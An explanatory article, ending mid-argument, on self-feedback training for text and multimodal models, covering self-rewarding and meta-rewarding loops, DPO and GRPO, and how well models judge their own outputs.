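# Self-feedback in the training of multimodal language models, and the human input it still needs

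## What self-feedback is and where people enter training

Self-feedback is a way of training an AI model in which the model evaluates its own outputs and those evaluations determine how its weights change. Researchers have tried it on text-only language models and on multimodal language models, which take in images, and sometimes other media, as well as text. Its main appeal is that it is cheaper and faster than paying people to evaluate the outputs. But the training helps only if the model's evaluations are right often enough, and a model may need a lot of human help to reach that point.

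A model that can both draw pictures and answer questions about them might be given the prompt "two cats on a red sofa". It draws four pictures, then checks each one against the prompt and scores it. It gives 0.9 to the correct picture, 0.4 to one with three cats, 0.5 to one with a brown sofa, and 0.2 to one with a single cat on a carpet. A training step then adjusts the weights so that the model draws pictures like the correct one more often, and the process repeats with another prompt.

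The model is called the generator when it draws and the judge when it scores. The score is the reward, the number used in training to measure how good an output was. Generating, scoring and updating make up one round of the loop, though researchers divide rounds differently. Some update after a few hundred outputs, while others produce many thousands, retrain once and call that a round. No person looks at a picture at any point in the example. If the judge had miscounted and given the three-cat picture 0.9, the same step would have trained the model to draw three cats.

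In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a loop very close to this one on BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance. BAGEL drew 16 pictures for each of 32 prompts at every step, for 380 steps, or about 195,000 pictures. The reward was the average log-probability that the image-reading part of BAGEL assigned to the prompt's words, given the picture. To check this kind of reward, the researchers paired a prompt for two cats with a picture of five, and the probability fell mainly at the word "Two". After training, BAGEL's score on GenEval, an object-focused test of whether pictures match their prompts, had risen from 84.0 to 89.5. Nobody labelled a picture during the run, but people had supplied plenty of input to the model's earlier training.

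### Before the loop starts

A language model begins with random weights. In pretraining, developers have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This objective does not separate good text from bad, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) express in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by giving every token the same coefficient, 1. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

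Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to requests paired with good responses. After it, the model says "Paris".

Learning from human preferences comes next. People see two responses to one prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a number, its reward. They assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). Then they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert gives about 10,000 instruction examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts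 for the reinforcement learning.

In self-feedback, the model replaces the people who compare responses, and often the reward model too. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

### Turning verdicts into learning

Whoever judges the outputs, an update makes some more probable and others less. The simplest method is to keep only the best outputs and train on them as though a person had written them. A kept output gets a coefficient of 1 and a discarded one gets 0, so the model learns nothing from a discarded output such as the three-cat picture. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. The best outputs can be chosen for each prompt or across all prompts. In his worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, the first method keeps one answer per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall keeps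 two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Overall ranking therefore favours easy prompts, and it relies on the judge's scores being comparable across prompts.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does use the bad output. Its raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for one prompt, with one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, reward minus a penalty for drift. The best possible model under that objective has a known form, and one can solve it for the reward:

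$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the model's probability for it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it vanishes when one subtracts the reward of one output from that of another. Write $\rho(y)$ for the fraction in the formula above, which measures how much more probable an output has become relative to the reference. Putting the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss with no separate reward model in it:

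$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The preferred output is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If training starts from the reference model, both logarithms are initially zero, so the loss on every pair starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69.

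The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that is large when the model ranks $y_l$ above $y_w$ and small when it ranks $y_w$ far above $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. But if the judge wrongly marks the three-cat picture as the better one and the model ranks the two pictures correctly, DPO treats the model's ranking as an error and gives the pair more weight. One variant, conservative DPO, assumes that some share of the labels is wrong. Lambert points out another weakness. The loss rewards only the margin, so the probabilities of both outputs can fall as long as the rejected one falls further, and it is not clear what becomes more likely instead.

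Group-relative reinforcement learning uses every output and also how far apart the scores are. Its best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematics. The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and each gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the four cat pictures, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. The correct picture gets +1.6, the three-cat picture −0.4, the brown sofa 0 and the cat on the carpet −1.2. Training raises or lowers each picture's probability in proportion to these values. GRPO also clips the update once an output's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, and it penalizes distance from a reference model.

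Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If the judge scores four near-identical pictures 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one gets an advantage of +1.7, more than the correct cat picture got, even though the 0.01 difference may be noise. Some researchers drop the division for this kind of reason.

However, subtracting the mean helps when a model judges its own outputs. Some prompts are easier to predict than others whatever the picture shows, but Huang and colleagues point out that this part of their reward is the same for every picture in a group, so subtracting the mean removes it. DPO and keeping the best output per prompt also compare outputs within a prompt. Scoring every output too high by the same amount therefore does no harm in these methods, but a fixed bias towards large, centred cats does, because it raises the scores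 of some pictures in a group relative to others.

### One model that reads and draws

A self-feedback loop for images needs a unified multimodal model, which can both interpret and generate images. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) divides such a model into encoders that turn each kind of input into internal representations, a backbone that combines these representations, and decoders that produce text or images.

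"One model" can include more than one network. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built BAGEL, described in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, from two transformer networks of equal size. The understanding branch handles text and the image features used for reading, while the generation branch handles the features used for drawing. The branches have separate weights and separate image encoders, but they are connected through the attention operation at every layer, where each can use what the other has computed. So when BAGEL scores its own picture, the weights that read it are largely not the weights that drew it. This still counts as self-feedback, but in a looser sense than when a text model scores its own essay with the same weights that wrote it.

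### Why recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it

A model can correct its own output partly because judging is a smaller task than generating. A verdict can be a single choice between "yes" and "no", while a paragraph or a picture takes a long series of choices, any of which can go wrong. A model may therefore paint a sofa brown even if it can recognise that the sofa should be red. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) describes unified models that recognise visual details they fail to put into their own pictures.

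Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) observed this difference in text in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and after each pass through the data asked both "what is the cure?" and "is this the cure?". The models could answer the yes-or-no question before they could produce the name, and they retained that ability better when later trained on unrelated facts. But when the researchers changed a fact, the models produced the new answer and still accepted the old one as well. A judge with this flaw would accept outdated outputs. Some wrong answers are also harder to reject than others. "The capital of France is London" is harder to reject than "The capital of France is Banana", and in self-feedback the model judges its own wrong answers, which tend to be plausible, like London.

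The evidence from mathematics points the same way, but it comes from a weak test. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used human annotators as the standard and found that models consistently judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions accurately than they had solved correctly. But a judge that called every step correct would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models judge better than one that approves everything. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), how well models check solutions also depends on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the solution's generator; strong and weak generators make different mistakes.

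*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that models lose their advantage when they have to write the specification themselves. The prompt "Two cats on a red sofa" is practically a specification already, but with "A nice birthday card", somebody has to decide what the judge should look for.

### Where people enter

That decision is one of eight places where human input can get into a self-feedback experiment.

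| Human input | What people supply | For the cat pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining data | Text, images and captions | Captioned photographs of cats and sofas |
| Instruction examples | Requests with good responses | Questions about pictures, with answers |
| Preference labels | Choices between two outputs | A mark on the picture with the right sofa |
| Examples of judging | Outputs with the verdicts they deserve | A three-cat picture with a score of 2 out of 5 |
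| Prompts and scoring rules | Tasks to practise on and criteria for the judge | "Count the cats, then check the colour" |
| Answer keys | Known correct answers | The number 2 |
| Outside tools | Other models or programs in the loop | An object detector |
| Final evaluation | A benchmark or human raters after training | A count of cats in new pictures |

Pretraining data is the easiest human input to forget because it is already inside the starting model. BAGEL's pretraining data included 500 million image–text pairs for reading images, mainly web captions and alt-text, and 1.6 billion pairs for drawing them. Some of the reading data also had annotations that tie words to places in an image. Deng and colleagues started from the weights of the language model Qwen2.5, the image encoder SigLIP2 and an image compressor from the FLUX picture generator, each with its own training history. *Ask,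 Solve, Generate* (2026) trains unified models on raw images alone, with no captions, question–answer pairs or preference labels, and calls this unsupervised. That is a fair description of this stage of training, but the models are already pretrained, and the rewards use fixed similarity measures that the researchers chose.

A small human contribution, such as the choice of scoring rule, can have a large effect on training. When Huang and colleagues replaced their prompt-probability reward with a request for a score from 1 to 5, BAGEL's GenEval score fell to 77.7, below the 84.0 it had before any of this training. People had to use a benchmark to choose between the two rewards. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a short list of written principles replaces many individual labels.

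Using outside tools can make it less clear what counts as self-feedback. *SRUM* (2025) trains BAGEL with help from an external segmentation model, which outlines objects to propose regions of a picture. BAGEL then checks the regions and assigns all the rewards, so this is still self-feedback. If the segmentation model gave the scores, it would be an external judge.

### Four meanings of "early stage"

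The worry that a model judges poorly "early on" runs together four different situations.

An early checkpoint is a model partway through pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta added judging to pretraining, where a model of 1.4 billion parameters had to continue a document by 128 tokens. They expected its continuations to be poor at first, so training initially relied on the original text and on rewrites by a stronger, finished model. The model's own continuations were to be rewarded later, once they were good enough. The stronger model also did the judging, so despite the paper's title, the experiment does not show that an early checkpoint can judge its own output.

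A small model stays small throughout training. Larger models picked up new facts faster in experiments by Davidson and colleagues, but size does not determine which model judges best. Huang and colleagues used BAGEL as the generator and tried outside judges of three sizes from one model family. The GenEval scores were 87.8 with the 8-billion-parameter judge, 88.3 with the 30-billion one and 86.8 with the 235-billion one. The score was 89.5 when BAGEL's own understanding branch, with about 7 billion active parameters, was the judge.

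A base model, which has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, may follow grading requests rather badly and still have the knowledge needed to grade. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples and had it predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give its answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 was between 0.50 and 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well above guessing, though the predictions were noisy and often too high. They were compared with another model's scores rather than people's, and the few examples are themselves human input on how to judge. Base models can even be better judges than instruction-tuned ones when the reward resembles their pretraining task. When Gemma3-12B judged BAGEL's pictures by the probability of the prompt, the pretrained version led to a GenEval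 score of 88.7 and the instruction-tuned version to 87.5.

A model can already be large and fully pretrained when it begins its first round of self-feedback. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a text model was trained on human-written examples before it scored its own answers. BAGEL had also been trained on all of its image–text pairs before Huang and colleagues used it to score pictures.

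## A text model that scores its own answers

Many later self-feedback loops, including some for images, adapt a method for text from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. Developers had usually frozen the reward model before training the generator, so only the generator could improve. Yuan and colleagues wanted a reward model that would improve too, and might eventually surpass what the original human data could teach.

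### From M0 to M3

The starting point, M0, was Llama 2 70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the collection's 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. Yuan and colleagues used only 3,200 of the English requests, each with an answer that people had ranked highest.

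They also needed examples of judging, but Open Assistant contains people's rankings of answers and no written verdicts. So they fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 3,200 examples alone and had this model write an explanation and a score for each ranked answer. They kept its verdicts only where the scores put the answers in the same order as people had. The model gave so many answers a 4 out of 5 that they discarded some of those too. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing.

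Under the scoring prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the request, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total.

Fine-tuning M0 on both sets of seed data gave M1. Another model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests in the style of the human ones, and M1 wrote four answers to each. M1 then scored each answer three times, because its scores varied between attempts, and the average became the reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair unless they tied, and the other two went unused. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then answered and scored in the same way, and DPO on 6,942 pairs gave M3.

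| Model | New training data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 3,200 instruction examples | – | 65.1% | – |
| M1 | The same, plus 1,630 judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs scored by M1 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs scored by M2 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

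Only two of the three iterations that Yuan and colleagues count use self-feedback, because the first is ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data. The process also used two outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the requests. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared versions saved every 200 training steps to decide when to stop training. The loop could probably run without Llama 2-Chat, since M1, M2 and M3 all wrote new requests successfully in a check of 30 cases.

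### What the loop improved and what the seed data improved

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests. For each one, GPT-4 decides whether the tested model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. M3 won 20.44% of these comparisons, more than Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%) at the time. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, also judged by GPT-4, M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. M1 and the baseline were about even, winning 30.5% and 30.9% of the time. Training on the judging examples alone therefore did not improve the answers, and the improvement came with the two rounds of DPO.

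The judge, by contrast, owed about four fifths of its gain in pairwise agreement with human rankings to the human seed data. Agreement rose by 13.6 percentage points with the judging examples and by only 3.0 more over both rounds of self-feedback. Rank correlation with people, however, rose more with self-feedback. It went from 0.253 to 0.279 with the judging examples and then to 0.349 with self-feedback. Ties are one possible reason for the difference. A judge that gives almost every answer a 4 cannot order many pairs, and the judging examples may have taught the model to use more of the scale.

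An experiment without the judging examples supports this. Yuan and colleagues ran the loop from the baseline model, which did not always follow the scoring format and tended to score answers 4. They got only 541 usable pairs in the first round of self-feedback and 429 in the second. The resulting models still beat the baseline but performed far worse than M2 and M3. The judging examples therefore helped but were not strictly necessary, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of better verdicts from that of having many more pairs to train on.

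The judge's improvement after M1 is harder to explain, because the new training data contained almost nothing that resembled judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scoring an answer is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at scoring.

The verdicts were more useful for comparing answers than for picking out excellent ones. When the researchers added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the fine-tuning data, instead of using preference pairs, the model did no better than the baseline (29% wins to 30%). People had ranked an answer first only 41.5% of the time when M1 gave it 5 out of 5. A random choice would have been right about 35% of the time, because the test prompts had 2.85 ranked answers on average.

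### Weak points of the first experiment

The judge's agreement with people depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt from earlier work that described five quality levels and asked the model to pick one. With that prompt, the baseline's agreement with human rankings was 26.6% instead of 65.1%, and the rank correlation was −0.18, so it tended slightly to give higher scores to answers that people ranked lower. The prompt made a larger difference than the 1,630 judging examples did, and the researchers needed human rankings to see which prompt was better.

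Answers also became much longer, from an average of 1,092 characters for M1 to 2,552 for M3, and the AlpacaEval judge is biased towards long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. Some of M3's gain is probably due to length, but the published results do not show how much. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged the problem. Human comparisons showed the same trend, but Yuan and colleagues made these themselves, on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. People also favour long answers, and hiding which model wrote them does not remove that bias.

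Mathematics barely improved. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 for M1 to 4.17 for M3, compared with 3.93 for the baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues point to the Open Assistant requests, few of which involve reasoning, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The model's own judgments may also be a cause. If a model cannot distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones, filtering them by its scores does not help (the generation-verification gap is near zero).

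This result came from one model in one setting, and later attempts with other models gave mixed results. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found only limited gains from the original judging method on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the preference pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold because the rejected answers were improving too. DPO learns from the contrast between the two, so the training signal kept weakening. When Wang and colleagues took the rejected answers from the original model and the preferred ones from a temporary, further-trained model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4% rather than 19.7%.

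The method's main attraction was that the judge changes along with the generator, but this means the judge can also get worse. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by flipping some of the rewards that Llama 3.1 8B gave itself on a safety task, until 72.1% agreed with GPT-5. In the two rounds after the first update, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points if the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 if they froze it.

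There is also a theoretical argument that a poor start matters less with every round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, describe the starting model by a number $\kappa_0$, the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to its most likely answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers has a $\kappa_0$ of about 1,000. In the worst case, the chance that a single round fails is at least of the order of

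$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could produce. Over several rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially. But the reward in this theory is the log-probability of the answer, with no written verdict, and "failure" means giving the model's own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. A model that becomes confident in a wrong answer counts as a success. The result explains how a loop can make a model more decisive, and it gives no reason to expect a poor judge to become a good one.

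### Judging the judgements

The original loop makes preference pairs only from answers, so it doesn't train the judge directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first released in July 2024) added a third role. The model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that evaluates its own judgements.

In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times. An answer's average score is its reward, as before. For each prompt, the researchers then take the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. That answer might score 5 in one judgement for being thorough and 3 in another for missing half the question. The model reads two of the answer's judgements at a time and decides which applies the scoring rules more accurately. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers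 weight the results to offset any preference for the first or second position. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, so a single answer can require 110 comparisons. The researchers convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and make a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-rated judgements. They then use DPO to train the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements together.

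Wu and colleagues also dealt with length. Instead of always preferring the answer with the top score $S_{\max}$, they treat all answers in the following range as equally good and prefer the shortest:

$$[(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min},\; S_{\max}]$$

With a best score of 5, a worst score of 3 and $\rho = 0.4$, every answer from 4.2 upwards counts as top quality. The rejected answer is the longest one in a similar range at the bottom of the scores. The researchers changed $\rho$ during training, from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth.

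The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. This statistic, from Dubois and colleagues, estimates the win rate if both models' answers were equally long. Most of the gain was possible without the meta-judge. Training on the original judging examples brought the model to 25.5%, and the old loop with length control brought it to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the model reached 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% with the old loop and length control, each with a margin of error of about two points.

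Length can still affect a length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending only on the length it was told to aim for. But this cannot easily explain the meta-judge's four-point advantage, because answers from the two final models had almost the same average length (2,003 and 2,005 characters). The timing of the advantage is odder, because the methods were nearly level after three rounds, at 35.5% and 34.9%, and the gap widened in the fourth, when Wu and colleagues were no longer training the judge.

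The researchers had stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge had become badly biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. This taught the judge to score more generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first. A meta-judge that runs on the same weights as the judge adds no independent check, and here it introduced errors of its own.

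The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% for the starting model to 66.6% after two rounds, then fell to 63.0% after four. The first version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test, and adds that the judge improved little on answers it had not written. A survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), gives the same likely explanation for the slowdown. On the model's own answers, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.0% to 79.3%, with ties left out. The loop without a meta-judge reached 78.4%, but after two rounds it was at 60.0%, compared with 72.3% for the loop with one, so training the judge mainly brought the improvement forward.

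Wu and colleagues say the method needs no extra human data apart from the judging examples. But those examples are based on the Open Assistant rankings, Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote the prompts, and people wrote the scoring rules. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, which may be why the judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings by less than half a point, compared with 13.6 points for Llama 2. When Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the size, replaced the model as judge, the win rate after the first round was 24.6%, against 27.9% with the model's own verdicts. Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

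### Judging one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a single score for a long mathematical solution is hard to give and too coarse to learn from, since a solution may go wrong in one line. To test this, they compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's. Agreement was 0.32 when GPT-4o scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps.

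Their loop therefore builds a solution step by step. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the other five:

$$\text{Score}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} O(s_i, s_j \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_1$ to $s_{l-1}$ are the steps so far, and $O$ is 1 if the model judges candidate $s_i$ better than $s_j$ and 0 otherwise. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair. The one with the most wins becomes part of the solution, and the model moves on to the next step. If all six candidates have the same score, the model redoes the previous step. Both candidates in a pair follow the same earlier steps, so DPO learns from the one step in which they differ.

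Preparing the model for this took far more outside help than the original recipe did. Zhang and colleagues started from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers had already specialised in mathematics. They took 28,889 worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection and had OpenAI's o1 divide them into steps. For the judging examples, they first trained a separate model on PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual solution steps, and used it to find pairs of good and bad steps. Then o1 wrote a reasoned verdict on each pair. They kept a verdict only if it matched the separate model's and stayed the same when the order of the two steps was reversed. That left about 4,200 judging examples for training and 500 for testing.

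Accuracy, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, rose as follows:

| Model and judging method | Before seed data | After seed data | After three rounds of self-feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, step by step | 36.1% | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 7B, whole solutions | 36.1% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 72B, step by step | 48.6% | 55.9% | 60.6% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.8% |

Judging solutions step by step worked better than judging them whole, which made the larger model slightly worse. But the seed data improved the models more than the loop did, especially the smaller one. The loop's gains also come partly from two very small benchmarks of the six, the competitions AIME 2024, with 30 problems, and AMC 2023, with 40. The 72B model solved three more problems on the first and five more on the second. Those eight problems account for about four fifths of its average gain from self-feedback.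 On MATH, a much larger benchmark, it went from 75.6% to 76.6%, while the 7B model improved more, from 69.5% to 73.3%.

The judge did not improve during the loop. On the 500 test examples, the seed data raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of self-feedback it was 92.2%. The 72B model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% with the seed data and was still 95.6% at the end. The correct verdicts in this test came from o1 and the separate step-judging model, so a high score means the model had learned to agree with them, including where they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that the model's abilities after seeding directly affect how well the later rounds work, and that more high-quality seed data might give better results.

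## When a model is too weak to check its own work

The judges described so far were all prepared for the task. One was prepared with human rankings, which raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% before it scored any answers for training, and another with verdicts from o1. Without such help, a model may judge so poorly that the answers it picks as best are no better than random picks. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure this without training the model.

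### How much a judge adds

Write $J(f)$ for the average quality of the answers that a model $f$ gives. On mathematics problems, this is the share of answers that are right. The model then judges its own answers, and the researchers discard some of them, or give them less weight, according to the verdicts. If $J(f_w)$ is the average quality after this step, the generation-verification gap is the difference:

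$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 40 of them are right. When it judges them, it accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 28 right and 24 wrong. About 54% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all the answers. The gap is 14 percentage points, so training on the accepted answers should help. If the model accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the accepted set is still 40% right and the gap is zero. If it accepts 40% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, only 28% of the accepted set is right, and training on it makes the model worse.

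It makes no difference to the gap whether the judge is strict or lenient overall. A judge that accepts 7% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones also produces a set that is 54% right, although the model must write ten times as many answers to fill it. Only the ratio between the two acceptance rates matters. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $a$ the judge's acceptance rate for right answers and $b$ its rate for wrong ones, then the share $p'$ of accepted answers that are right follows from

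$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, the ratio of 1.75 turns odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 7 to 6.

A judge that is wrong very often can still be useful if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Song and colleagues point out that a judge with the opposite tendency can also be useful if people check a small set of answers, see that it favors wrong ones, and reverse its verdicts. No such correction works when a judge's verdicts are unrelated to answer quality.

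A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain one point at most, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question $x$ by the largest gain still possible there, and then takes the average over questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f_w) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right]$$

If every question were like the example, the relative gap would be 14 points out of a possible 60, or 23%.

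Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement. The answers must vary in quality, since no judge can select among identical ones. The verdicts must be informative, which the gap measures. And after the update, the retrained model's answers must be about as good as the accepted ones. If they fall short by $\varepsilon$, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

### Small judges and large ones

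Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They chose base models because later training could confound the results, and the few chat models they tried did show less regular patterns. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once, with four worked examples in its prompt.

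They tried three ways of judging. In the simplest, the verdict was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification followed by a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The last was a knockout tournament, in which the model compared answers two at a time and the winners advanced. The table gives results for seven of the models, in percentage points except for the accuracy and the relative gap.

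| Model | Answers right | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, reasoned score | Relative gap, reasoned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |
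| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves because they lack the minimum reasoning and instruction-following ability needed. Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits this explanation. It solved about one problem in nine and gained almost nothing from its own verdicts in any format. But the other two small models in the table gained 2 to 3 points from one-word verdicts and almost nothing from verdicts that included reasoning. These two models may have been able to recognize some correct answers but unable to write useful critiques.

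One-word verdicts don't reliably improve a model, though. The figures in the table come from keeping roughly the top fifth of answers to each question. When Song and colleagues instead kept every answer to which Qwen-2 0.5B gave a probability of at least 0.8, the model lost 6.6 points rather than gaining 3.4. Even the much larger Qwen-1.5 14B lost accuracy with one-word verdicts. The researchers reported results at the cutoffs that worked best, and finding those cutoffs requires an answer key.

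Combining one-word verdicts with reasoned scores helped some weak judges without any new labels. With Qwen-2 1.5B, the verdicts alone gave a gap of 5.3 points and the scores alone gave 2.8, but keeping only the answers that passed both tests gave 7.7. The combination did not help Qwen-2 0.5B, whose reasoned scores were too poor to add anything.

When models gave reasoned scores, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. It rose with every increase in model size in the Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Yi-1.5 families, while in Qwen-1.5 it dipped once but otherwise rose. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and neither did gaps measured with one-word verdicts.

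Some of this growth would appear even if larger models judged no better than small ones. In terms of the acceptance rates above, the relative gap on a question is

$$\frac{p(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

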